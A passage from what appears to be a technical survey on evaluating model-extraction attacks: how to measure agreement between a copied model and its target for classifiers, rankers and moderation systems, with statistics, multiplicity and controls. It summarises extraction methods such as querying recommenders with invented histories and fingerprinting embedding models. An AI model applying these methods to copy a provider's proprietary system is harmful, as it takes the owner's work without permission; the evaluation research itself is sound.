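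Suppose a loan model has a branch for applicants under 21 with very high incomes, and one real applicant in 10,000 reaches it. A test on 1,000 real applications has about a 90% chance of containing no applicant who reaches it, so a copy without the branch could easily score 100%. But if the branch covers 5% of the input space, about 50 of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from that space will reach it.

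In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, which Oksuz and colleagues cite, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) measured agreement on both test data and 3,000 uniform inputs, and found the same trends in both. The spam filter shows that this doesn't always happen. It also shows that uniform sampling can miss branches, because a branch that handles many real emails may take up almost none of the input space. Testing a claim of full recovery therefore requires both samples, and even perfect agreement on both wouldn't prove it.

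If each model is a single decision tree, a tester who has both can compare them exactly instead of sampling inputs. Each leaf covers a block of the input space, so the tester can take every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and check whether any input reaches both. If the two leaves in every overlapping pair have the same label, the trees are functionally equivalent. Two trees with 200 leaves each have 40,000 pairs to check.

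Khouna and colleagues can prove from queries alone that a copy matches its target everywhere, but they need an interface that returns more information than most do. Given a point and a region around it, the interface must return the nearest input in that region with a different label. If there is no such input, the whole region has one label. Their method divides up the input space in this way until no region is left unexplored, which completes the proof. An interface that returns only labels isn't enough to prove a match everywhere.

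### Separating the target's answers from the copy-maker's data

Someone who already has data like the target's has an advantage that does not come from querying it. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of a copy's success came from that data and how much from the target's answers.

In one experiment, researchers gave the copy-maker a random part of the target's training set and trained copies on it in three ways. One copy learned from the target's full scores, one from the target's labels, and one from the correct labels with no access to the target. They repeated this with 1% to 100% of the training set. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

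The three copies reached nearly the same accuracy at about the same speed. The accuracy of copies trained on the target's scores shows that the amount of data mattered much more.

| Task | Copy with 10% of the training data | Copy with 50% | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.21% | 92.09% | 95.54% |
| MNLI | 77.85% | 81.94% | 83.64% |

Shafran and colleagues then let the copy-maker fill the query budget with inputs from elsewhere, such as pictures of house numbers or sentences from Wikipedia. The extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for someone with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% for someone with half of it.

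To find out why the extra queries worked, the researchers altered the target to give its real answer only when its confidence was above a threshold, and a plausible false answer otherwise. Unfamiliar inputs then mostly received false answers, so they no longer revealed much about how the target handled its intended task. Copies that relied on such inputs became less accurate, and many were no more accurate than copies made without extra queries. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which resembled the task's own sentences.

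They conclude that the target is mainly a labelling service for someone who has suitable data, and that it may not be a cheap one. They estimate that paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One method that needs no real pictures takes 20 million queries, so it would save money only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than this, because the copy-maker's inputs came from the target's own training set, where the target's labels are mostly correct. Two of the three copies therefore learned from nearly identical labels, so a large difference between them was unlikely. The result for full scores is more informative but may not hold for other tasks. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiment, a student with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data gained about 25 points from its teacher's logits.

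Shafran and colleagues also judged success by task accuracy alone. A model trained on correct labels may be as accurate as a copy but much worse at reproducing the target's mistakes, so their results don't show how much training on the target's answers contributes to agreement with the target. The same three-way design could measure this if the copy-maker's inputs were new to the target and the tester measured agreement as well as accuracy.

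### Why published results are hard to compare

Differences in what copy-makers know also make it hard to compare one paper with another. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers by what data the copy-maker had, what the target returned, and whether the copy used the target's architecture. There are four kinds of data (from the same source as the target's, from a related source, from an unrelated one, or none), three kinds of output, and two possibilities for the architecture, which makes 24 combinations. They argue that papers can be compared fairly only if they share the same combination. The most common combination contains at most 11 papers, and six combinations contain none.

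Papers in the same combination may still report different things. Task accuracy is the most common measure, agreement is often missing, and only seven papers report whether the target itself started from a pre-trained model. Category labels are also inconsistent. Some researchers reserve "data-free" for methods that use no real data at any stage, while others apply it to methods that train an image generator on real pictures and then send the generated images to the target.

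The papers also test a narrow range of tasks. All but two use CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and copying generally works better on MNIST's handwritten digits than on harder images. One method in the review copied digit classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that every paper report both agreement and task accuracy. Developers of a new method should compare it with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge, and remove each of its components in turn to see which help. The number of queries is more informative when compared with the size of the target's training set. Methods that use real pictures typically need at most one query per training example, while some that generate their own pictures need a hundred or more.

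Their rule about combinations is right for deciding which of two methods is better, but it would be too strict for measuring how much a particular kind of knowledge helps. That requires comparing across combinations while holding everything else fixed, as Shafran and colleagues did in their experiments.

### How precise an agreement figure is

Two published figures may also differ by chance. If a copy agrees with its target on a share p of n independently drawn inputs, the usual 95% margin is

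1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95% agreement on 1,000 inputs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 93.6% to 96.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

The formula fails when the two models never disagree, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead find the highest disagreement rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no disagreements. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a rate of about 3/n. Finding no disagreements in 3,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 different answers a day on a service that handles a million daily queries.

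These margins assume that the test inputs are independent. If the 1,000 inputs are ten near-identical messages from each of 100 customers, the copy will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. The real margin is then closer to the 4.3 points for 100 inputs.

Comparing two copies on the same inputs requires a different calculation. If copy A agrees with the target on 950 of 1,000 inputs and copy B on 940, only the inputs on which exactly one of them agrees with the target help show which copy is better.

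| Inputs where only A matches | Inputs where only B matches | A's lead | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1 point | 1.4 points |
| 12 | 2 | 1 point | 0.7 points |

A's lead could easily be luck in the first row but probably isn't in the second. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two percentages.

All these margins describe particular copies. To test a claim about a method of copying, the tester has to build several copies with that method and see how much their scores vary. Khouna and colleagues, for instance, ran each experiment with five random seeds.

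### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Even a precise agreement rate doesn't show which inputs the copy gets "wrong". Two copies that each agree with the target on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10%, if their mismatches fall on different inputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that a copy with high agreement is only one of many possible copies, which may treat the same person differently.

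They took one copy as a reference, generated many variants of it, and used two measures from earlier work on models of similar accuracy:

- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the reference.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the reference.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and 50 variants, and each variant disagrees with the reference on two inputs, with no overlap between variants. Discrepancy is only 2%, because no variant disagrees on more than two inputs, but ambiguity is 100%, because every input has a variant that disagrees on it.

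Baltz and colleagues made the variants using dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training, but the researchers applied it to the finished copy. They used ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%, and drew 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for the text task because it took more computing. For each dataset, they trained one target on 60% of the data and used 20% for queries and 20% for testing. They then made one copy of the target with each of two extraction methods, using the same architecture as the target.

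Three of the tasks used US census data to predict whether a person had a job (ACSEmployment), earned over $50,000 (ACSIncome) or had stayed in the same home for a year (ACSMobility). Three used medical images, and the last was to classify the sentiment of financial text. The table's ambiguity and discrepancy figures are for dropout rates of up to 3%, except for the chest X-rays, where the paper gives a single range as dropout increases.

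| Task | Agreement with the target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment | above 94% | 28% to 65% | 3.8% to 5% |
| ACSIncome | above 91% with one method, mostly above 85% with the other | 20% to 74% | 8% to 10% |
| ACSMobility | near 100% with one method, above 94% with the other | 40% to 100% | near 0% |
| Chest X-rays | about 96% | 30% to 74% | below 4.4% |
| Retinal scans (one method) | 92% to 93% | 73% to 79% | – |
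| Breast ultrasound | about 81% | over 80% at 3% dropout | – |
| Financial text | 92% to 94% | 14% to 32% | – |

(Baltz and colleagues plot the discrepancies missing from the table without giving figures.)

They conclude that high agreement does not make a copy interchangeable with its target, and that many people could get a different decision depending on which near-equivalent copy someone uses.

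### What the variants can support

The ambiguity figures are high, but they depend heavily on the number of variants. Suppose each variant has a 0.1% chance of changing its answer to a given input, independently of the others. Each variant then agrees with the reference on about 99.9% of inputs, but ambiguity still rises as the tester adds variants.

| Number of variants | Expected ambiguity |
|---|---|
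| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Adding variants can raise ambiguity but never lower it. The ACSMobility results fit this pattern. Every person got a different answer from at least one of the 5,000 variants (100% ambiguity), but no single variant changed the answers for more than a tiny share of people (near-zero discrepancy). The text task looks more stable than the others partly because it had a tenth as many variants. If its variants changed their answers independently, its ambiguity of 32% with 500 variants could rise to as much as 98% with 5,000.

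Another difficulty is that each variant is the same copy with some of its internal values switched off, not a separate extraction from the target, and a copy-maker would have no reason to use it. Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that dropout produces only variants close to one copy, and suggest that the full range of possible copies is probably wider. Repeating the extraction and comparing the resulting copies would test this. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained copies of their clothing classifier, the disagreements fell mainly on unusual images.

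Ambiguity also compares the variants with the reference copy, not with the target. Applying the same dropout to the target would be a useful control. If the target's variants were equally ambiguous, the instability would be a general property of such networks and would provide little evidence about copying.

The discrepancy figures are better evidence. On ACSIncome, at least one variant gave a different answer from the reference on 8% to 10% of people, although agreement with the target remained fairly high. An average agreement figure would hide this substantial difference between two specific models. Discrepancy still measures only the worst of 5,000 variants, so a report should also give the typical disagreement between two variants, which does not grow with the number of variants. For individual inputs, the share of variants that give a different answer is more informative than whether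 any do, because it distinguishes a close call, where 40% differ, from an input where only one in 5,000 differs, which is hardly worth reporting.

### Differences between groups

The remaining mismatches may also affect some people more than others. For the three census tasks, Baltz and colleagues compared the variants' predictions for white and Black people, using four standard measures of fairness. One is *statistical parity*, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Another is *equal opportunity*, the same difference among only the people for whom a positive prediction is correct.

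The measures varied little between variants on ACSMobility and more on ACSIncome and ACSEmployment. With one of the extraction methods, both statistical parity and equal opportunity shifted. (The paper's discussion names ACSMobility as one of the two more variable tasks, which conflicts with its results.) Here too, the variants are altered versions of one copy, so the results show that models with similar agreement can treat groups differently, but not how often real copies would do so.

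Fairness measures can also miss differences between a copy and its target. If the target approves half of each group and the copy approves the other half, both have perfect statistical parity, but they disagree about everyone. To find out whether the copy treats a group the same way the target does, a tester should measure agreement within that group.

Suppose a copy agrees with the target on 95% of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. It could agree on 97% of the majority and only 77% of the minority. With 100 people, the margin of error on the 77% is about eight points either way, and reducing it to three would take about 760 people from that group. The tester therefore has to recruit extra people from small groups, then weight the results by each group's real share of the population when calculating the overall figure.

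## Comparing rankings

Search engines, recommenders and rerankers (which improve the order of documents found by a faster search) return an ordered list instead of a label. Even a very good copy would nearly always fail a test that required it to return exactly the target's list, because ten items can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. A useful measure has to give partial credit, and it should give more for the first few places because users look at those. They may also be all that a tester can see, since deployed recommenders typically return only the top of their ranking, according to *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026).

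### Correlation over the whole list

Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same n items, one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item ahead, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical lists, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's correlation has the same range but depends on how far each item moves. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's positions in the two lists,

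ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it gives extra weight to long moves. If the target's order is A B C D E and a copy moves A to the end, Kendall's tau is 0.2 but Spearman's correlation is 0.

Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's correlation accounts for where in the list a change occurs. Suppose the target returns A B C D E, one copy returns B A C D E, and another returns A B C E D. Each copy has one discordant pair out of ten, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, for both, and Spearman's correlation is 0.9 for both. Yet the first copy has a different top result from the target, while the second has only swapped the last two. Both formulas also need a full ordering of the same items, which few interfaces provide.

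### Giving the top more weight

The simplest alternative is top-k overlap, the number of items that appear in the first k places of both lists, divided by k. It ignores everything below place k and the order within the first k. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) points out that two top-ten lists with the same items in opposite order would count as very close. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten share eight items, their overlap is 80% but their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 67%.

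Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that could handle lists with only some items in common, gave high ranks more weight, and moved in only one direction as the tester compared more of the lists. Their answer, rank-biased overlap (RBO), is a weighted average of the overlap at every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) × the sum of p^(d−1) × overlap at depth d, over d = 1, 2, 3, …

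The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. If a user reads the first result and then goes on to each further result with probability p, they read 1/(1 − p) results on average.

The formula assumes infinitely long lists. If the sum stops at depth five, two identical lists score only 1 − p⁵, or 0.41 when p is 0.9. A common remedy is to assume that the overlap at the last visible depth continues below it. The table applies this remedy to the two copies.

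| Measure | B A C D E | A B C E D |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-4 overlap | 1 | 0.75 |
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| RBO, p = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

RBO separates the two copies clearly when p is 0.7 and hardly at all when p is 0.99. Published values vary this widely. *Order-Disorder* (2022), a paper on copying rerankers, uses 0.7. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) recommends 0.9. PyTerrier, a software library for search research, uses 0.99 by default, according to its page *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*. These values correspond to users who read about 3, 10 and 100 results, so an RBO score means little unless the report also gives p.

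### Missing items and ties

Two top-ten lists rarely contain the same ten items, and a tester usually doesn't know how either system ranks the items it left out. Fagin and colleagues therefore adapted Kendall's method to lists with different contents. They take every pair of items that appear in at least one list and add up penalties.

| Where the two items appear | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both items in both lists | 0 if the order is the same, 1 if it is reversed |
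| Both in one list, only one of them in the other | 0 if the item in both lists ranks higher, 1 if it ranks lower |
| Each item in a different list | 1 |
| Both in one list, neither in the other | a value the tester chooses, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose the target returns A B C D and the copy returns B A E F. The six items form 15 pairs. The reversed pair A and B adds 1 to the distance, and so does each of the four pairs that combine C or D with E or F. The copy's order for C and D is unknown, as is the target's order for E and F, so a neutral tester adds half a point for each of these two pairs. The other eight pairs add nothing, because A and B rank above the rest in both lists. The total distance is 6, or 5 if the tester assumes the copy and the target agree on the unknown pairs.

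Ties can also distort the comparison. If both systems give several documents the same score and then sort them by document ID, the lists will match for a reason unrelated to either model. Breaking ties at random instead makes an exact duplicate look imperfect. A tie can mean, for instance, that two items deserve the same rank or that their order is unknown. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) proposes three versions of RBO for different meanings of a tie and shows that their scores can differ substantially from those of the original measure.

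### Matching the target's order and ranking well

All these measures compare the copy with the target, whereas ranking quality, the counterpart of task accuracy, compares a list with outside evidence of what is relevant, such as people's judgements or the item a user chose next. In recommender tests, *Recall@10* is the share of users whose next choice appears in the top ten. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. *NDCG* accounts for degrees of relevance. A common version divides each result's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up these values, and divides the total by the highest total that any order could achieve.

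In the earlier example, suppose that B is the only relevant item. The target ranks it second, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5. The copy that returns B A C D E has a higher reciprocal rank, 1, even though its top-1 overlap with the target is zero.

Yue, He and colleagues (2021) found a similar split in practice in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. Their targets were sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the items chosen so far. They trained three kinds of target (NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec) on each of three datasets, covering film ratings, Steam games and Amazon beauty products. Each target returned its top 100 items without scores. The copy-maker knew the target's architecture but had no real user data, and could submit 5,000 invented user histories.

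Yue and colleagues compared two ways of inventing histories. One picked every item at random. The other began with a random item, asked the target for recommendations, added one of them to the history and repeated these steps. Averaged over the nine combinations of target and dataset, agreement, measured as the overlap between top-10 lists, was 45% with random histories and 57% with histories built from the target's own recommendations.

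In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated both methods on three datasets, again with 5,000 histories. They added a third method, in which a language model played the user and chose items from the target's lists. Both papers include BERT4Rec on Steam, an especially informative case.

| Model | Recall@10 | Top-1 agreement | Top-10 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2021 experiment | 84.6% | – | – |
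| Copy from random histories | 83.8% | 19.9% | 49.0% |
| Copy from recommended items | 79.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Target, 2025 experiment | 84.5% | – | – |
| Copy from random histories | 84.7% | 50.3% | 58.4% |
| Copy from recommended items | 83.1% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Copy from items chosen by a language model | 83.3% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

In both experiments, the copy made from random histories had the highest recall of all the copies and the lowest agreement with the target. In the 2021 experiment, it was nearly as good a recommender as the target but gave the same first recommendation only a fifth of the time. Yue and colleagues suggest that a copy can still learn from random histories which items tend to follow the last one chosen. That is enough to predict many users' next choice, but not to reproduce the rest of the target's list.

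The table also shows that agreement figures carry over poorly from one implementation to another. With the same dataset, architecture and number of histories, top-1 agreement from random histories was 20% in one paper and 50% in the other. The difference is larger for BERT4Rec on beauty products, where random histories gave top-10 agreement of 4% in 2021 and 70% in 2025. A new method should therefore be compared with the old one in the same code, as Zhao and colleagues do. Their method had the highest agreement of the three in most cases, but random histories gave higher agreement with BERT4Rec on beauty products and video games sold on Amazon.

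### Agreement without copying

Rankings need a floor just as labels do. *Order-Disorder* includes an unusually useful control, which is to compare each copy with the wrong target.

The two targets were public rerankers based on BERT-Large and MiniLM, two pre-trained language models. For each of 6,980 real Bing queries, the copy-maker saw how the target ordered the candidate passages and turned that order into pairs, each with one passage ranked above another. The copy, a smaller BERT model already trained to rank passages on a separate public dataset, learned to reproduce those preferences. The researchers then tested the copies on 43 other queries for which professional assessors had graded the passages.

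| Copy made from | Top-10 overlap with BERT-Large | Top-10 overlap with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| MiniLM | 68.6% | 77.0% |

The copy of MiniLM shares 77.0% of its target's top ten, but a copy of the other reranker shares 68.4%, so only 8.6 points are specific to having copied MiniLM. For BERT-Large the difference is only 2.7 points. With 43 queries, even that may be luck. If overlap varied between queries with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is only an assumption, the margin on each average would be about 4.5 points. (A query-by-query comparison of the two copies could be more precise.)

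Another control could change the conclusion, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The experimental settings describe a reranker trained on human relevance labels, without access to either target, and report its top-10 overlap with BERT-Large as 75.3%. If so, a model that never queried BERT-Large matched it better than all three copies made from its rankings, which scored 66.1% to 72.1%. The discussion of results instead describes 75.3% as the overlap between two models trained with different random seeds, which would make it a guide to the highest overlap a copy could be expected to reach.

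The copies also ranked well. On the 43 graded queries, NDCG was 71.3% for the copy of MiniLM, 74.3% for MiniLM and 71.4% for the model trained on human labels. The paper also reports quality on the 6,980 Bing queries, but the copies learned from the targets' answers to those queries, so these results are not an independent test.

For a recommender, the simplest control is a popularity ranking, which shows every user the same bestsellers. It can often agree with a target because recommenders favour popular items. When Yue and colleagues measured how high one of their Steam targets ranked games, the most popular fifth had an average NDCG of 0.31, compared with 0.01 for the middle group and 0.00 for the least popular fifth. A copy that had learned little except which games sell well would therefore share part of the target's list. Neither recommender paper reports how well a popularity ranking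 agrees with the target. Zhao and colleagues include a reference model trained on real user histories, but they call it a surrogate, their term for a model that learns from the target's lists, so it can't show how much agreement to expect without copying.

For a search engine or reranker, the natural control is a standard public ranker. This could be BM25, a long-established formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, or a neural ranker trained on public relevance labels. A tester should use the strongest one available.

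The floor may be much lower for retrievers, which use an embedding model to turn the query and each document into vectors that represent their meaning, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Caspari and colleagues in which the top-ten lists of different embedding models had low and highly variable overlap, even when the models represented text in similar ways. High overlap between two retrievers is therefore stronger evidence of copying than the same overlap between two rerankers working on the same passages.

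Raelijohn and colleagues use these differences to identify the embedding model behind a search service. They run several known models on the same public documents, send identical queries to the service, and eliminate any model that returns a different set of documents. Ordinary questions can separate the models, but finding one that eliminates every wrong candidate may take many attempts, so they also tried strings of random letters, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself. Some queries still distinguished the models when a reranker processed the results. The method works only if the service uses one of the candidate models and the tester has the same documents, so it can recognise a known model but not an unknown copy of one.

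Some embedding services return the vectors themselves, and *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) studies how to copy commercial models through such interfaces. Comparing two models' vectors number by number can miss a copy, because rotating all of a model's vectors in the same way changes the numbers but leaves the angles between them, and hence the rankings, unchanged. Comparing the lists that the two models retrieve avoids this problem.

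### Querying the target twice

A tester should also send the same inputs to the target twice and compare the two sets of lists.

As with labels, the overlap between two lists the target returns for the same input measures the target's noise but isn't a strict ceiling on how well a copy can match it. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that replaces a tenth of each recommendation list with random items. If the provider drew new replacements for every query, the target would match itself on about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its top ten. A copy that reproduced the original list without the noise would match the target on about 90%.

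The defence reduced one copy's top-10 agreement from 63.9% to 44.8%. Randomly replacing items in the test lists would by itself have reduced it only to about 57.5%, so training on noisy lists must have made the copy itself worse. The copy also became a worse recommender, with recall falling from 46.7% to 39.7%.

### The candidate pool

Agreement can also depend on the set of items the two systems rank. To save computing time, Yue and colleagues tested their recommenders on 101 items per user, made up of the user's real next choice and 100 random items. Two unrelated rankings of 101 items will share about 10% of their top tens by chance. If they ranked the full catalogue of 54,542 beauty products, they would share about 0.02%.

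The lowest top-10 agreement in their results was 4.3%, for the BERT4Rec copy made from random histories on beauty products. This is worse than guessing if they measured agreement on the 101 items, but over 200 times better than guessing if they used the full catalogue. They say they evaluated on the 101 items, but a result so far below chance is hard to explain unless they measured agreement on the full catalogue.

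A small random pool also changes the difficulty of the test, because most items in the pool are obscure and irrelevant to the user. Any competent recommender can put the right item near the top. The rest of the top ten is filled with items that neither model scores much above the others, so small differences between the models decide their order. This can make top-1 agreement look high and top-10 agreement look low.

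The tester should give both rerankers the same candidate documents. If three documents in the target's top ten never reach the copy, the two top-ten lists can't overlap by more than 70%, even if the copy has exactly the same parameters. If the candidates differ, the tester should present the result as a comparison of whole search systems.

Sharing an index can have the opposite effect. Fagin and colleagues compared the top 50 results of seven web search engines on 750 queries and found that two competitors, AOL Search and MSN Search, returned very similar lists. Both got some of their pages from the same supplier, Inktomi. HotBot also used Inktomi, but its results were only moderately similar to theirs, which suggested that it ranked the pages differently. Two engines may therefore return similar results because they share a supplier of documents, even if neither copied the other's ranking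 model.

### Personalisation and updates

Many search engines and recommenders adjust their results to the user's history, location or device. Suppose two accounts send the target the same query and their top-ten lists share seven items. A copy that receives only the text of the query has to return the same list for both accounts. At best, that list contains the seven shared items and three of the other six, so its average overlap with the two lists can't exceed 85%. The tester should either give the copy the same information about the user or query the target from new accounts with identical settings.

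Overlap also depends on when the tester queries each system. If a search engine adds two documents that enter its top ten, its overlap with a copy that matched the old list perfectly drops to 80%, even though the copy hasn't changed. The tester should therefore query both systems at about the same time, and can separate out the effect of the index by also comparing the order of the documents that both systems hold.

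Retraining can alter a list even when the catalogue stays the same. Oh and colleagues trained four recommenders on records of places people visited, then retrained each one after removing one random visit out of about 190,000. They kept the random seeds and all other settings fixed. The average RBO between the old and new lists ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the model. In their reported comparison of ranking quality, each model's mean reciprocal rank changed by less than 0.001.

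Their explanation is that training rewards a recommender for ranking the user's real next choice highly but does little to fix the order of everything else. A carefully chosen deletion had a larger effect, reducing the RBO of the most stable model from 0.93 to 0.67.

These RBO scores probably reflect the whole list more than its top. Oh and colleagues give 0.5 as the RBO of two randomly shuffled lists, which is the value when every depth has equal weight. With their recommended p of 0.9, random lists of the 5,597 places in the data would score about 0.002. However, they report similar drops in the Jaccard index for the top ten, so the results that users see are also unstable.

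A copy made from last month's recommender may disagree with this month's version because the provider has since retrained the recommender. If the provider kept the old version, the tester can compare the copy with it directly. The tester can also measure the overlap between the old and new versions' rankings to see how much agreement the update alone removed.

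## Predicting a moderation system's decisions

A moderation system decides what happens to the posts, comments and pictures that people upload to a platform. It may remove an item, put a warning on it, restrict it to adults or leave it alone. A copy has to predict these decisions. Testing whether it does is harder than testing ordinary classification because removals are rare and a classifier is often only one part of the process.

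### How a post becomes a decision

Many platforms begin with a classifier that scores each post for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, then decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free scoring service, suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review, or act against accounts that submit flagged content. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to use such scores. A human moderator can decide every case with the score as a guide, the system can send people only the cases near a threshold, or it can act on every score above the threshold without human review.

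One platform may combine several of these. Bluesky, a social network, mainly uses nine moderation labels, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Software from an outside company assigns six of them, including "porn" and "self-harm", while human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

Some decisions depend on information outside the post. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million logged moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole discussion under review. Moderators removed others because the author's account was too new or had a poor reputation score. A copy that receives only the text can't predict such decisions, so the tester should either give it the missing information or exclude these cases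 and say so.

### Scores, decisions and policy

Someone who claims to have copied a moderation system could mean any of three things.

| Claim | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| The copy reproduces the scores | both systems' scores for the same posts |
| The copy predicts the final decisions | what each system removes and keeps |
| The copy-maker has recovered the policy | the inferred rules and the target's decisions on new posts, chosen to separate those rules from other plausible ones |

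A copy can match every score and still get decisions wrong, because it lacks the target's threshold or doesn't predict what the target's reviewers will decide. It can also match the decisions with quite different scores, as long as each score falls on the same side of the threshold as the target's. And it can make the right decisions using the wrong rule. Suppose a platform bans posting a private person's phone number, and the copy removes every post that contains a phone number. Their decisions will match until someone posts a restaurant's number, which the platform allows but the copy removes.

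*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) attempts to infer policy from decisions. The researchers started with over 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits and a classifier for each subreddit. They selected the comments that at least 85 of the classifiers would remove, grouped them by topic, and read them to identify the norms they broke. They found eight norms, including bans on personal attacks, pornographic links and abuse of moderators. The list is a useful description of what moderators remove, but it isn't precise enough to decide borderline cases. It also leaves out rules specific to a few subreddits, because the researchers excluded comments that only a few classifiers would remove.

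Decisions can't reveal a rule that no post in the sample triggers. Majumdar and colleagues gave language models Bluesky's policy, which they divided into 177 rules, and asked which rules supported each decision on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. One model, Gemma 4, never cited 50.3% of them. (The rules a model cites may not be the ones that determined its answer.)

### Agreement when removals are rare

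Suppose a target removes 200 of 10,000 posts. A copy that removes nothing agrees with it on 98% of posts. Another copy removes 150 of those 200 posts and 50 that the target kept.

| | Target removes | Target keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy removes | 150 | 50 |
| Copy keeps | 50 | 9,750 |

The second copy agrees with the target on 9,900 posts, or 99%, one percentage point more than the first copy, which removes nothing. *Precision* and *recall* distinguish the two copies much better. Precision is the share of the copy's removals that the target also removed, here 150/200, or 75%. Recall is the share of the target's removals that the copy also removed, which is also 150/200 for the second copy but zero for the first. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.75 for the second copy and 0 for the first. Many papers report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low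 if either is low. The second copy's F1 is 0.75.

All these figures treat the target's decisions as correct, even when the target is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues instead compared models with human annotators who applied Bluesky's policy. The annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe, whereas Bluesky had labelled only 0.6%, or about six posts. The best model, Gemini 3.5, applied the policy better than Bluesky did, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.22, but it would be a poor copy of Bluesky. It had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67% against the annotators, so it must have flagged about 33 posts. Even if those included all six that Bluesky labelled, its precision against Bluesky's decisions would be only 18%.

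Rare removals also make recall imprecise. In the example, the 99% agreement has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the 75% recall has a margin of six points because it is calculated from only 200 removed posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 20 removals, and the margin on recall would grow to 19 points.

One remedy is to test on a sample with a larger share of removed posts, but the tester then has to weight the results by the real proportions before calculating precision. Otherwise, the precision will be inflated. Suppose the tester uses the 200 removed posts and only 200 of the posts the target kept. The copy still finds 150 of the removed posts and wrongly removes about one of the kept posts. Its precision rises from 75% to 99%, although the copy has not changed.

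An overall recall of 75% may also hide large differences between policy categories. If 140 of the 200 removals were for spam and 60 for harassment, the copy could have found 135 of the spam removals (96% recall) and 15 of the harassment removals (25% recall). Such a split is plausible where software handles one category and people handle another.

A stricter test is whether the copy also names the right rule. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used this measure on two datasets. One contains sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. The other, PluRule, contains pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment broke a rule. Half of the PluRule comments are compliant, so a model that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. For this reason, Mazzoni and Failla also report results separately for compliant and rule-breaking comments.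 When they give a model extra information, they keep the list of possible rules the same, because a shorter list makes the right rule easier to guess.

### Pairs of posts that differ in one detail

Matched pairs can show whether a copy follows the target's rule or a different rule that gives similar results. For the ban on private phone numbers, the tester could write 100 pairs of posts that differ only in whether the number belongs to a neighbour or a restaurant. If the target removes only the post with the neighbour's number in every pair, a copy that removes all posts with phone numbers will match it on half of the posts but on none of the pairs. The tester should therefore count a pair as a match only if both decisions match.

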